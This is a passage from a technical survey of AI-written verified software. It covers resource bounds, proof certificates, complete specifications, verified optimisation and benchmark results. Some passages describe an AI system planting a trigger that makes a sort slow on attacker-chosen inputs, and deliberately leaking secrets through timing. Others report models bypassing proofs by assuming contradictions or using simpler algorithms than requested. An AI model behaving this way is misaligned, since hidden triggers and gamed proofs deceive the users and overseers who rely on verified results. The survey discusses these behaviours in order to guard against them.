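For many programs, software can find the bound automatically. One method is amortised resource analysis, which Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost introduced for memory use. It assigns some units of "potential" to each element of a list, and each step of the program uses up one unit. If the program never runs out of units, the potential of the input is an upper bound on the number of steps.

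The analysis records the potential in the types. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (Chu, Guo and Hoffmann, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes a squared distance by walking down two lists of coordinates at once. It makes as many recursive calls as the shorter list has elements. If each element of the first list carries 1 unit, the bound is the length of the first list. If every element in both lists carries half a unit, the bound is the average of the two lengths. Any amounts *q*₁ per element of the first list and *q*₂ per element of the second give a valid bound if *q*₁ + *q*₂ ≥ 1. The analysis collects such inequalities from the whole program, and a standard solver for linear optimisation picks the amounts that give the lowest total. The finished typing is a certificate, because a checker can confirm each step locally without a solver.

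Insertion sort needs more than a fixed number of units per element, because the number of comparisons it may need grows with the square of the list's length. One unit for each pair of elements is enough. A list of length *n* has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is exactly the bound proved above. The first element belongs to *n* − 1 of these pairs, so when `sort` removes it, *n* − 1 units become available, just enough to compare it with each remaining element.

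Chu and colleagues implemented the method for the language Standard ML, using potentials that are polynomials in the size of the data. They report tight bounds for 20 test programs that use exceptions or similar jumps, 14 of which earlier techniques could not analyse. The analysis fails on some programs that have a bound, because finding bounds is undecidable in general.

### Languages that allow only polynomial time

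A language's grammar can also rule out slow programs. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed polynomial in the length of its input, such as 5*n*³ + 2. In 1992 Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook described a small language that can express exactly the functions computable in polynomial time.

Structural recursion alone doesn't guarantee this. Let `double` be a function that returns a list twice as long as its input, and consider

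```
explode([])      = [0]
explode(x :: xs) = double(explode(xs))
```

Both functions pass the structural check. Yet given a list of 30 elements, `explode` returns one with more than a billion. The growth compounds because `double` recurses on a list that another recursion has produced.

Bellantoni and Cook's language forbids this by dividing every function's arguments into "normal" and "safe" ones. A function may recurse only on a normal argument, and the result of a recursive call may go only into a safe position. A program can inspect a safe value or extend it a little, but can't recurse on it. The language rejects the definition because the argument of `double` has to be normal and the result of `explode(xs)` is safe.

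It also rejects insertion sort, in which `insert` recurses on the list returned by `sort(xs)`, because the rule doesn't account for that list being no longer than `xs`. The language can still express sorting through a different program that obeys the rule, but it excludes many natural algorithms. In 1999 Hofmann proposed a fix that admits insertion sort by requiring a token for every list cell a program builds. The program can get tokens only by taking other cells apart, so no result can be larger than the input. Types that carry potential later used the same kind of bookkeeping.

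Polynomial time is a weak guarantee for a customer with a deadline. A program that takes *n*<sup>10</sup> steps needs 10<sup>30</sup> of them to process 1,000 elements. These languages exclude exponential growth, but someone still has to prove a numerical limit on the running time.

### A certificate for a loop

CrossCheck, a system from November 2026, produces such numbers for C and C++ programs. To suit an untrusted author, it splits the work between a plugin for the Clang compiler, which searches for a bound and writes a certificate, and a small checker, which validates the certificate using only integer arithmetic. Dall'Olio has a proof in Lean that the checker is sound, meaning that if it accepts a certificate, no run of the program in that certificate exceeds the stated bound, whether or not the run has ended.

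Hoare's division program shows what such a certificate contains:

```
r := x;  q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := q + 1
```

The certificate annotates the loop with an invariant and a potential. The invariant, here *y* ≥ 1, is a condition that holds before every pass. The potential, here *r*, is a termination measure that must fall by at least a fixed amount on every pass. The certificate also gives *x* as an upper limit on the potential at the start. The checker must confirm that *r* is at least 1 whenever the loop continues and that each pass lowers *r* by at least 1. It follows that the loop makes at most *x* passes.

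To confirm an inequality without searching for a proof, the checker uses Farkas multipliers, named after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. First, write each inequality in the form "expression ≤ 0":

- The invariant gives 1 − *y* ≤ 0.
- The loop test gives *y* − *r* ≤ 0.
- The checker has to establish 1 − *r* ≤ 0, which means that *r* is at least 1.

The certificate gives a multiplier for each known inequality, both of which are 1 here. The checker multiplies, adds, and compares each variable's coefficient with the one in the claim: (1 − *y*) + (*y* − *r*) = 1 − *r*. A sum of expressions that are at most 0 is also at most 0, so the claim holds. In general, the multipliers are natural numbers, and the claimed expression (or a positive multiple of it) must equal the weighted sum plus a constant that is zero or negative.

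The proof that the potential falls works in the same way. Let *v* be the value of *r* before a pass, so *r* − *v* ≤ 0. Adding 1 − *y* ≤ 0 gives *r* − *y* + 1 − *v* ≤ 0, so the new remainder *r* − *y* is at most *v* − 1.

If each test and each assignment counts as one step, a pass takes 3 steps, the last test takes 1 and the two opening assignments take 2. The total is at most 3*x* + 3, or 3,003 for *x* = 1,000. The program takes that many steps when *y* = 1. It takes only 33 when *y* = 100, but the checker can't express the better bound, because that bound depends on *x*/*y*, which is not a linear expression.

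Now suppose an AI system claims the bound with the weaker invariant *y* ≥ 0. The known inequalities are then −*y* ≤ 0 and *y* − *r* ≤ 0, which add up to −*r* ≤ 0. The left side of the claim 1 − *r* ≤ 0 is greater than the left side of this sum by 1, so the checker rejects the certificate. No other multipliers work, and the rejection is correct because the program runs forever when *y* = 0.

The plugin finds potentials and multipliers with the solver Z3, but the checker would treat a certificate from any other source the same way. Dall'Olio discloses that Claude wrote CrossCheck's cost logic and checker, their soundness proofs, and the plugin. Lean's kernel checked the proofs but not the code that reads certificate files. To test that code, Dall'Olio changed one number at a time in accepted certificates. The checker rejected 1,983 of the 2,029 altered versions, and the bounds in the other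 46 held in every test run.

In *CrossCheck II*, Dall'Olio (2026) tested the plugin on 29 small programs from a standard collection for timing research. Given the sizes that the programs actually pass to their functions, it bounded 142 of 220 loops, and 131 of these bounds equalled the collection's own figures. It also bounded 165 functions, and the checker accepted certificates for 161 of them. Most failures involved loops controlled by values that the plugin doesn't track, such as those read from memory. It handled sorting poorly. It found no bound for a loop in insertion sort, and it derived a bound of 3,148,271 steps for a merge sort of 256 elements because it counted each of the 511 calls as merging the entire list. On 553 programs written to challenge cost analysers, it certified bounds for 147, while two established tools, which produce no such certificates, bounded 288 and 264.

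These are limits of automatic search, and an AI system that understands the algorithm may do better. The certificates have a separate weakness, because the checker's theorem concerns the program inside the certificate, and the plugin has to translate the C code into that program correctly. In C, a function's "static" variables keep their values from one call to the next, but an early version of the plugin reset them at every call. As a result, the checker accepted a certificate that was valid for the translated program but wrong for the original. Dall'Olio found the mistake by reading the code, and corrected it. CrossCheck can also compare a certificate with a second, independent translation, which would have caught this mistake. The comparison succeeded for 152 of the 161 certificates.

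### From steps to seconds

A bound on steps gives a bound on time only if one knows how long each step can take, which is difficult on a modern processor. Reading a number from memory may take a few clock cycles if it is in the processor's cache, and hundreds if it isn't. The duration also depends on which instructions came before. Even a single step in the mathematical model may involve a lot of work. Lean's integers have no maximum size, and comparing two numbers of a million digits takes far longer than comparing 3 with 2. The limits proved for some Lean programs in *Quadratic reset bounds for finite maximal prefix codes* (2026) account for the size of the numbers, but they are explicitly limits within a cost model, not theorems about elapsed time.

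Engineers who build brakes or flight controls need a limit in seconds. They use worst-case execution time analysis, which examines the compiled program for a particular processor. According to Dall'Olio, industrial tools combine three parts:

- **Flow analysis** bounds the passes of each loop and excludes paths that the program can never take.
- **Micro-architectural analysis** works out how long each piece of machine code can take, given the possible states of caches and pipelines.
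- **Path analysis** combines the two to find the most expensive path through the whole program.

Path analysis usually solves an integer linear optimisation problem in which each unknown is the number of times a piece of code runs. Suppose a loop makes at most 100 passes, and each pass takes either a 50-cycle branch or a 10-cycle branch. The simple loop rule gives a bound of 100 × 50 = 5,000 cycles. If flow analysis shows that the 50-cycle branch runs at most 20 times, the bound falls to 20 × 50 + 80 × 10 = 1,800 cycles.

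CrossCheck supplies loop bounds and path costs but has no model of the processor. Its costs can represent time on simple processors, where an instruction takes equally long whatever ran before it. Dall'Olio notes that such fixed costs don't exist in general for processors with caches or speculative execution. The loop bounds are still useful as input to a full timing analysis of those processors, provided the compiler hasn't changed how often the loops run.

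Other software on the same processor can also delay a program. Interrupts, for example, make the processor pause its current work to respond to a device. Suppose the program needs 100 units of time, and an interrupt that takes 10 units can arrive at most once every 50 units. Two interrupts may arrive in the first 100 units, which delays the finish to 120. A third may arrive before then, which delays it to 130. No fourth interrupt can arrive before 150, so the program finishes by 130. CrossCheck's checker can verify this kind of calculation too, assuming that a unit of cost takes one unit of time and that no interrupt is waiting at the start.

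Memory for unfinished calls needs a separate bound. When a function makes two calls in a row, their times add up, but the second call can reuse the first's memory, so the rule takes the larger of the two amounts instead of their sum. If each call needs at most *F* bytes and calls nest at most *n* deep below the first, (*n* + 1)·*F* bytes are enough. The recursive insertion sort nests one call per element. At 100 bytes per call, a list of a million elements would need about 100 megabytes, and many systems allow only 8 megabytes for unfinished calls by default. Proving a bound of this kind would have revealed in advance that GPT 6 Astra's compressor could crash.

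On an ordinary server, stopping any program that exceeds its time limit is simpler than proving that it will finish in time. This works on any hardware, but the user gets no result if the program is stopped. A proof matters most where a late answer is as bad as a wrong one, or where an attacker could benefit from making the program exceed its limit.

### What a program can still do within its limit

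A worst-case bound allows a program to take less time on some inputs than on others. Suppose the specification allows *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, and an AI system submits a merge sort that switches to insertion sort whenever the list begins with 7, 7, 7. The program meets its specification. Anyone who knows the trigger can send a server that runs the program lists that begin with the three sevens and continue in descending order. Sorting each list of 1,000 elements then takes nearly fifty times the 10,000 comparisons that suffice for merge sort. Henniger and colleagues mention code that is deliberately slow on some inputs as a danger of leaving speed to the AI system. A tighter limit leaves less room for such code, and this program would fail if the limit were *n*⌈log₂ *n*⌉ comparisons.

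Timing can also reveal secrets. If a program compares a password with the correct one letter by letter and stops at the first difference, an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough learns how many letters matched before it stopped. The attacker can then guess a password of eight lower-case letters one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts instead of up to 26<sup>8</sup>, about 209 billion. Insertion sort's running time similarly reveals information about the order of a list, since sorting 1,000 elements takes from 999 to 499,500 comparisons depending on their order. A hostile program could even leak a secret byte deliberately, by looping as many times as the byte's value before it returns the correct answer.

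An upper limit on running time, however low, does not stop a program from leaking secrets through its timing unless the limit leaves no room for variation. This is because the limit applies to each run separately, while a leak is a difference between two runs. The proof must instead show that two runs with the same public inputs and different secrets take equally long. In *Formalization of Security*, a handbook chapter, Barthe (2026) describes two versions of this requirement. The constant-resource policy requires that total resource use not depend on secrets. The constant-time policy, which is common in cryptography, assumes that an attacker sees which way every branch goes and which memory addresses the program uses, so it requires that neither depend on secrets. Some versions also require this of the operands of instructions whose duration varies.

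Silva and colleagues rule out timing leaks with a logic that proves a program takes exactly *t* steps. If the formula for *t* contains no secret, the step count reveals none. To make such proofs possible, they restrict the language to bounded loops and to conditionals whose branches take the same number of steps. A sorting program can meet these restrictions by going through all pairs of positions in a fixed order and putting the smaller number of each pair first, doing the same work whether or not the two numbers change places. It makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons on every list of *n* numbers, which removes the leak and ensures that no list of that length can trigger a slower run. But a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order then takes 499,500 comparisons instead of 999.

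Even an exact step count is not enough for the most sensitive cryptographic code, where a difference of a few clock cycles can make an attack possible. Henniger and colleagues expect languages like theirs, which hide the details of execution from the programmer, to remain unsuitable for such code.

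## When does a specification leave nothing to the AI system's choice?

Some specifications allow exactly one output for each permitted input, so that the AI system can choose how a program computes its result but not what the result is. One can prove that a specification is of this kind before any program exists. Let pre(*x*) mean that the input *x* meets the precondition, and let post(*x*, *y*) mean that *y* is an acceptable output for *x*. The specification is complete for input-output behaviour if two conditions hold:

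- **Existence:** ∀*x*. pre(*x*) ⇒ ∃*y*. post(*x*, *y*)
- **Uniqueness:** ∀*x*, *y*₁, *y*₂. pre(*x*) ∧ post(*x*, *y*₁) ∧ post(*x*, *y*₂) ⇒ *y*₁ = *y*₂

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∃ "there is some", ∧ "and", and ⇒ "implies". The first formula means that every permitted input has an acceptable output. The second means that no permitted input has more than one. Any two total programs that meet a complete specification return the same result on every permitted input.

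A specification for finding the maximum of a list of integers can have the precondition that the list isn't empty and the postcondition that the result *r* is in the list and no element is greater than *r*. An acceptable output exists because every nonempty finite list has a greatest element. It is unique because if *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both acceptable, both are in the list, so neither is greater than the other and they are equal. Without the clause "*r* is in the list", both 3 and 4 would be acceptable for the list 1, 3, 2. If the precondition were dropped, an empty list would have no acceptable output, because it has no element to return.

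A contradictory specification satisfies uniqueness because it has no acceptable outputs, so it can't have two different ones. The existence condition rules out such specifications. A proof of total correctness also establishes existence, because the program's own output is acceptable, but trying to prove existence first can reveal a contradiction before the AI system spends days looking for a program that can't exist. Both conditions hold trivially if no input meets the precondition, so someone should also check that at least one does.

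### Sorting numbers and sorting records

If a specification requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input, only one output is possible for each list of integers. Suppose *y*₁ and *y*₂ are both ordered permutations of the same list. They contain the same integers equally often, so they have the same smallest element, and each must begin with it. Removing that first element from both leaves two ordered lists that are still permutations of each other. Repeating this until nothing is left shows that *y*₁ = *y*₂.

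Suppose the specification requires a program to sort customer records by age, and the input is Ann (30), Bob (25), Cem (30). Bob must come first, but Ann and Cem can follow in either order. Proving that only one output is allowed would therefore require showing that Ann's record equals Cem's, knowing only that their ages are equal. The proof fails at this step, which shows where the specification is incomplete. For ten customers of the same age, the specification allows 3,628,800 orders, and the AI system chooses among them.

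One remedy is to break ties by a customer number that no two records share, and another is to require a stable sort. A sort is stable if elements that count as equal keep their input order (Cohen and Sakaguchi, *A bargain for mergesorts*, 2024). A formal clause could require that, for every age, the records with that age form the same list in the output as in the input. This clause fixes the order within each age, and "in order" fixes which ages come first, so the only acceptable output is Bob, Ann, Cem.

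### Testing a specification for completeness

An ordinary verifier can check whether a specification allows only one result for each input. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, call a program twice on the same input and have Dafny prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only the called program's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification forces the results to be equal.

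If the proof fails, the tool looks for a second program that meets the specification but behaves differently. It makes small changes to the code, keeps the versions that Dafny still accepts, and compares them with the original on generated inputs. One program in the study computes how many rungs someone must add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. Dafny also accepted a version that always returns 0, whereas the original returns 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

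Of 3,910 Dafny methods, 587 had complete specifications. This ratio is weak evidence of how often careful authors write complete specifications, because most of the methods come from VeriEquivBench, where a language model wrote two specifications for each problem, one meant to be strong and one labelled weak. The labels are more informative, since 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong in single-method files allowed more than one output. In a smaller collection labelled by people, 19 specifications had the same fault.

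AI systems can run such checks while writing specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) gives its agent a similar check, in which the verifier tries to prove two results equal. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) instead searches for a second acceptable output near the intended one. This search can reveal a gap but can't prove that there is none.

A complete specification can still be wrong. "In descending order, and a permutation of the input" also allows only one output, but the wrong one for a customer who wants ascending order. Silva, Amaral and colleagues found a real specification that allowed only one behaviour, which was not the one described in the task.

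### A language without executable code

Henniger and colleagues built Djinnlang, the language behind the speed comparison above, around existence and uniqueness. People write only constraints on inputs and outputs. A conventional program, the translator, converts each function's constraints into Dafny text with gaps, which the AI system has to fill with:

- a proof that the constraints allow at most one output;
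- a proof that every permitted input has an output;
- executable code that always halts;
- a proof that the code meets the constraints;
- where needed, proofs of further promised properties, and proofs that any function used in the constraints receives only permitted inputs.

The AI system may add helper definitions but can't change the statements it has to prove. At every check, the translator regenerates these statements from the human-written file and confirms that they appear character for character in the submission. It also rejects any submission that contains a Dafny command for skipping a proof, such as `assume`. Dafny then checks the code and proofs.

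Constraints specify a result, not the steps to compute it, so an author can define one function as the reverse of another. In Djinnlang, the result of reading a number from text is the integer that prints as that text. The proof that this result is unique then requires that no two integers print alike. If the printing function omitted the minus sign, 5 and −5 would both print as "5", and the proof would fail.

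Henniger and colleagues also recommend stating the same requirement in several ways. Their specification for printing a number defines each digit as a remainder after division by 10, and also requires every character to lie between "0" and "9". If someone mistypes 10 as 100, the two requirements contradict each other for some numbers and the existence proof fails.

The largest Djinnlang program is the translator itself. Its specification has 4,088 lines, which produce 2,106 proof obligations. A language model first wrote a throwaway translator in Python, and Henniger and colleagues checked its output by hand. GPT 6 Astra then wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof over several days, at an estimated cost of $1,950. The finished translator regenerated its own obligations byte for byte and rechecked the entire proof, which made the Python version unnecessary.

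This work exposed four bugs in the draft specification, each of which had prevented the AI system from completing a proof. After people corrected the draft, the AI system produced the whole translator in one run.

The translator's specification is nearly as long as its code, so people save little by reading it instead of the code. Error messages and deliberate repetition account for part of the length. The saving is larger for the Sudoku solver, which has 70 lines of specification for the 448 lines of optimised code that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote.

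### Tasks that come with a complete specification

Complete specifications are easiest to write when something outside the program already determines the right answer, as the definition of a mathematical function does. The square root of a natural number *n*, rounded down, is the natural number *r* for which *r*² ≤ *n* < (*r* + 1)². So *r* is 0 when *n* is 0, 1 when *n* is 1–3, 2 when *n* is 4–8, and so on. These ranges cover every natural number and never overlap, so there is always exactly one answer. Whether a choice remains can depend on what the function returns. A function that returns the length of the longest increasing subsequence of 1, 3, 2 must return 2, but one that returns the subsequence itself could return either 1, 3 or 1, 2.

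Cryptographic algorithms have complete specifications because two devices can communicate securely only if both follow the same rules down to the bit, so published standards spell out the computation. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) transcribes such standards into Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two texts side by side. It also runs the Lean version on official test cases and proves mathematical properties of it, for instance that decryption reverses encryption except with negligible probability.

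AI agents then prove that the real code agrees with the transcribed standard. Ho and colleagues verified 16,700 lines of Rust in and around SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. The first component, part of an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers, took about six months. By September 2026, an agent took about a week to formalise, implement and verify another algorithm, and human review took a few more days. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI system proved that an existing implementation of the cipher ChaCha20 follows its published standard, without changing the executable code.

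A compiler's specification comes from the formal definitions of two languages. The compiled program may do only what the source program allows. This fixes the behaviour but not the machine code, since many machine programs behave alike, and an AI system can use that freedom to make the code faster. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra improve a verified C compiler without changing its correctness theorem. On 29 test programs, the compiled code ran in 11.7% less time than code from the original compiler.

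A compiler that rejects every program would meet this requirement, because it never produces wrong code. A complete specification must therefore state which programs have to compile. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) includes the condition that the code generator always produces a result for a well-formed program.

Search problems often have short specifications because an answer can be easy to check even when it is hard to find. The rules of Sudoku are enough to check an answer, but a puzzle may have several solutions or none. Henniger and colleagues therefore ask for the solution that comes first when the grid is read as a single long number, or a report that no solution exists. Factorising 12 raises the same issue, because "two factors greater than 1 whose product is 12" allows both 2 × 6 and 3 × 4. Asking instead for "the prime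 factors in ascending order" leaves only 2, 2, 3. Narrowing a specification to one answer can make the task harder, since a solver that finds a valid Sudoku solution must still rule out all earlier ones.

### Replacing a slow program that people trust

If a trusted program already exists, it can serve as the specification for a faster one. Call the trusted program *f* and its replacement *f*′. The requirement is

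∀*x*. *f*(*x*) = *f*′(*x*).

Existence and uniqueness hold automatically because the only acceptable output for *x* is what *f* returns. Nobody has to write a new specification, and *f* can be the simplest correct program, however slow.

In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) tested an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol by giving it a function in Lean and requiring a faster version with a proof that the two are equal. The acceptance check inserted the submission into a fresh copy of the project, so the agent couldn't alter the original function. The check allowed only Lean's three standard axioms and rejected `partial`, `unsafe` and commands that substitute different code when the program runs.

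The first test used the 189 reference programs of Verina, a collection of small programming tasks. One finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence by trying both to take and to skip each element, which can require checking 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations for *n* elements. The agent's version works from the end of the list and records in a table the best length starting at each position, which takes on the order of *n*² steps. It ran about 4,470 times as fast on the test inputs. The proof needed a lemma relating each table lookup to the original recursion, for every remaining part of the list and every possible preceding element.

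For the second test, Ye and colleagues needed complete applications, but few exist in Lean. Other agents therefore translated 40 programs into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust, and tested each translation against its original. The optimising agent then chose functions to speed up in 17 of the translations.

| What was timed | Faster | Average speed-up | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina functions | 156 of 189 | 1.85× | 1.12× |
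| Rewritten functions in applications | 92 of 92 | 1.86× | 1.40× |
| Whole applications | 47 of 51 scenarios | 1.12× | 1.08× |

The averages are geometric means, and Verina functions without an improvement count as 1. A few very large gains raise the Verina average. The largest, about 128,000×, came from replacing a loop that adds up numbers with a formula. The median is close to the 1.12× average that an earlier study measured between identical programs, where the only difference was timing noise. To guard against such noise, Ye and colleagues timed each pair of programs nine times in alternating order. Whole applications gained less than individual functions because most of their code stayed the same.

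The proofs connect the optimised Lean program to the Lean translation, but only tests compare the translation with the original. Across all 40 applications, the translations failed about one in eight of the hidden tests that the originals passed. The optimised applications still took nearly seven times as long as the originals on average. For now, the results support using the method for programs already written in Lean much more than moving existing software to Lean.

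A program proved equal to a reference also has the reference's bugs, and the proof doesn't show that the new program is faster. In this study, such proofs covered only functions whose effects Lean can describe, which excludes functions that read files or use the network.

The method allows an agent to specialise a program for common inputs without risking errors on others. A sorting program, for example, could first check whether the list is already in order. If it is, the program returns the list unchanged. Otherwise, it calls the reference program. The agent then only has to prove that the reference program also leaves ordered lists unchanged.

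### What a complete specification leaves out

A complete input-output specification leaves open which algorithm the program uses, how much time and memory it takes, and what its timing reveals. SymCrypt's Rust code is written to avoid timing leaks, but Ho and colleagues prove only that its results are correct and that it doesn't crash. They trust the compiler and the hardware, and rely on separate tests of the compiled code to look for leaks.

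In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to implement 77 classical algorithms and prove the programs correct. Another model then judged whether each program that passed verification used the requested algorithm. It rejected more than a quarter of the Gemini-3 Flash solutions that the Dafny verifier had accepted. Some had bypassed the proof, for example by assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a version of union-find (which tracks which items belong to the same group) without the step that makes it fast. Both versions of union-find return the same answers, so no input-output specification could distinguish them. If the customer wants the named algorithm for its speed, the specification can require that directly with a bound on running time.

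### When several outputs should be acceptable

Sometimes the user doesn't care which output the program returns. *Position* (2026), a paper on why natural language shouldn't fully replace formal languages, distinguishes this indifference from preferences that the speaker has but leaves unsaid. A failed uniqueness proof doesn't show which applies, so a person has to decide. For example, either of two equally short routes may do, but the order of two customers with the same age may matter to another program that reads the list.

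Forcing a single answer can rule out faster programs, as with the Sudoku solver, and even correct ones. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), which tests how well language models write specifications, one model's overly complicated specification rejected correct solutions. Henniger and colleagues plan to let specification writers relax the uniqueness requirement for matters such as the exact wording of an error message.

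Programs that run several tasks at once often need this freedom too. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) notes that many concurrent and distributed programs allow more than one result. If two people request the last ticket at the same moment, either may get it, but not both. Randomness is easier to handle. A password generator has to return different results on different runs, but an author can treat the random bits as part of the input and then specify the output completely.

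Specification writers can also keep the uniqueness condition but weaken its conclusion from *y*₁ = *y*₂ to *y*₁ ≈ *y*₂, where ≈ means "the same in every respect that matters". For the customer list, ≈ could mean that the two lists have the same ages in the same positions. For a compiler, it could mean that two machine programs behave alike.

Ye and colleagues propose a similar relaxation for replacing one program with another. Computers round decimal numbers at each step, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Requiring strictly equal results would therefore forbid a faster order of addition even where a tiny error is harmless. The AI system may freely choose any difference that the weaker relation ignores, so Ye and colleagues recommend deriving the relation from what the rest of the software can observe.

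## How often can AI systems write a program together with its proof?

By late 2026, AI agents could prove nearly every contest-sized program correct, usually within minutes and for about a dollar. They finished about 60% of the software repositories in the main test of whole projects. They still failed on large systems whose proofs need hundreds of lemmas (intermediate results). Such rates depend on how many attempts the AI system gets and what it receives at the start.

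### Generate, check, repair

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, describe the basic loop of "vericoding", their word for having a language model write verified code from a formal specification.

1. A script gives the model the specification, in a file with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model writes text for the gaps.
3. The script inserts this text into the original file, which keeps the specification intact, and searches it for known ways of bypassing the checker.
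4. The verifier checks the completed file.
5. If step 3 or 4 fails, the script sends the error messages to the model, which revises the program, the proof or both. The loop ends when a file passes or the attempts run out.

The error messages often show what is missing. For insertion sort, Lean might report that it still needs a proof that `insert` keeps a sorted list sorted. The model can then prove this as a separate lemma and resubmit.

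This loop filters finished outputs, but a system can instead constrain the model while it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Constrained generation sets the probability to zero for tokens that can't lead to a permitted text. This works well for grammar, because software can check whether an unfinished line can still become a well-formed program. For example, it can exclude a closing bracket right after "if x ≤".

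Constraints of this kind can't guarantee correctness in general. Once the model has written the program and the theorem, the software would have to determine whether the theorem has a proof in order to exclude every token that can't lead to one, and no procedure can decide that for every theorem. Still, Lean can check each completed step of a proof and report the goals that remain, so an agent can drop a bad step without discarding the rest.

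### Choosing a program that is easy to prove

The AI system chooses the program as well as the proof, and some programs are much easier to prove correct than others that return the same results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, give the example of finding the largest element of a nonempty list. One program follows the structure of the list:

```
max([x])         = x
max(x :: y :: t) = larger(x, max(y :: t))
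```

The specification requires that the result be in the list and that no element be greater than the result. The proof assumes both requirements hold for y :: t and shows that they hold for x :: y :: t. The result is either x or the maximum of y :: t, and both requirements follow immediately in either case.

The other program goes through the list while remembering the largest element so far:

```
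max(x :: xs)     = go(x, xs)
go(b, [])        = b
go(b, y :: ys)   = go(larger(b, y), ys)
```

The same induction fails here because its assumption is about `go(b, ys)`, while the recursive call starts from `larger(b, y)` instead of `b`. The author has to prove the more general claim that, for every starting value `b` and every list `ys`, `go(b, ys)` is the maximum of `b :: ys`. The specification doesn't mention starting values, so this lemma is needed only because of how the program is written.

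An agent that writes the program first may spend hours on failed proofs before it discovers a problem with its approach. Li and colleagues instead have the agent draft several short plans before it writes any code. Each plan includes a sketch of the program, the library functions it will use, and the induction and lemmas that the proof will need. The agent discards plans whose arguments don't work and picks the one it expects to need the least proof effort.

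They compared this method with a plain agent and with one told to finish the program before the proof, using four models and three sets of Lean tasks. Joint planning solved the most tasks in all twelve combinations of model and task set, beating the better alternative by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.7, it solved 75% of the 189 Verina tasks, 48% of 77 classical algorithms and 22% of 108 tasks taken from real software libraries. Each configuration ran only once, and the smallest gain on the library tasks was five tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the consistent lead across all twelve combinations is better evidence. Planning only the program helped less than joint planning on the first two sets, and on the library tasks it did worse than not planning.

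The easiest program to prove correct may be a slow one. For example, a program can find a number in a sorted list by checking each element in turn, which has a simple proof. Repeatedly halving the range where the number could be is far faster, but the proof needs an invariant about the remaining range. An ordinary input-output specification accepts both programs, so Li and colleagues told every agent which algorithm or order of running time they expected, and didn't count solutions that ignored this.

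### The vericoding benchmark of September 2025

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and ran their loop with nine models on most of those that passed quality checks. The models usually had five attempts per task. The headline success rates of 82%, 44% and 27% count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. No single model did that well:

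| Language | Best single model | At least one of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus both automate much of the proof, but Verus uses Rust's machine integers, so a Verus proof must also show that no calculation overflows. In Lean, the models had to write out more of the argument, and they received the state of their proof only five times, whereas a person writing Lean sees it constantly. The collections also differed somewhat between the languages. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations, so some of the solved tasks were easier than the originals.

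These numbers are now out of date. On the 189 Verina tasks in Lean, the best single model in September 2025 wrote an accepted program and proof for 15%. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 with joint planning reached 77%. The newer agents could also run Lean while they worked and spend up to $30 per task, so better models account for only part of the gain.

### VeriContest, before and after

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, May 2026), a benchmark of about a thousand problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, seemed to show that proofs were still too hard for AI systems. Each problem has an English description, an expert-reviewed Verus specification, a Rust program that the site's automatic judge accepts, and a Verus proof. Xie and colleagues wrote the first 91 by hand. A coding agent drafted the rest, and people reviewed them.

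The best of ten models, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program from the English description for 92% of the problems. Given the specification and a correct program, it wrote a valid proof on its first attempt for only 13.95%. It produced the specification, program and proof together for 5.29%. A later version of the paper gives the last two figures as 13.82% and 6.76%.

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of VeriContest. The paper's tool, Rust-Prover, turned 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems. Three agents working in parallel finished in about 35 hours for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the slowest took 70 minutes.

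The two results come from very different tests:

| | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Attempts | one output | up to 40 official checks, and any number of trial runs |
| Proof language | Verus | Lean |
| Starting material | specification and program | also the English description, worked examples and other accepted proofs |
| Proved | 13.95% of problems | all 1,325 theorems |

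To make the comparison fairer, Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model received only the specification and program, and had up to ten attempts. It proved 18 of the 50 at the first attempt and 49 in the end, at a median cost of $0.92. At the first attempt, the newer model did better on these problems than GPT-5.5 had done on the whole set. However, the Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them in training, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before.

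The rise from 18 to 49 shows that retrying helps, but not how much the error messages contribute. If every attempt had the same 36% chance of success as the first, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 99% of the time, even without error messages.

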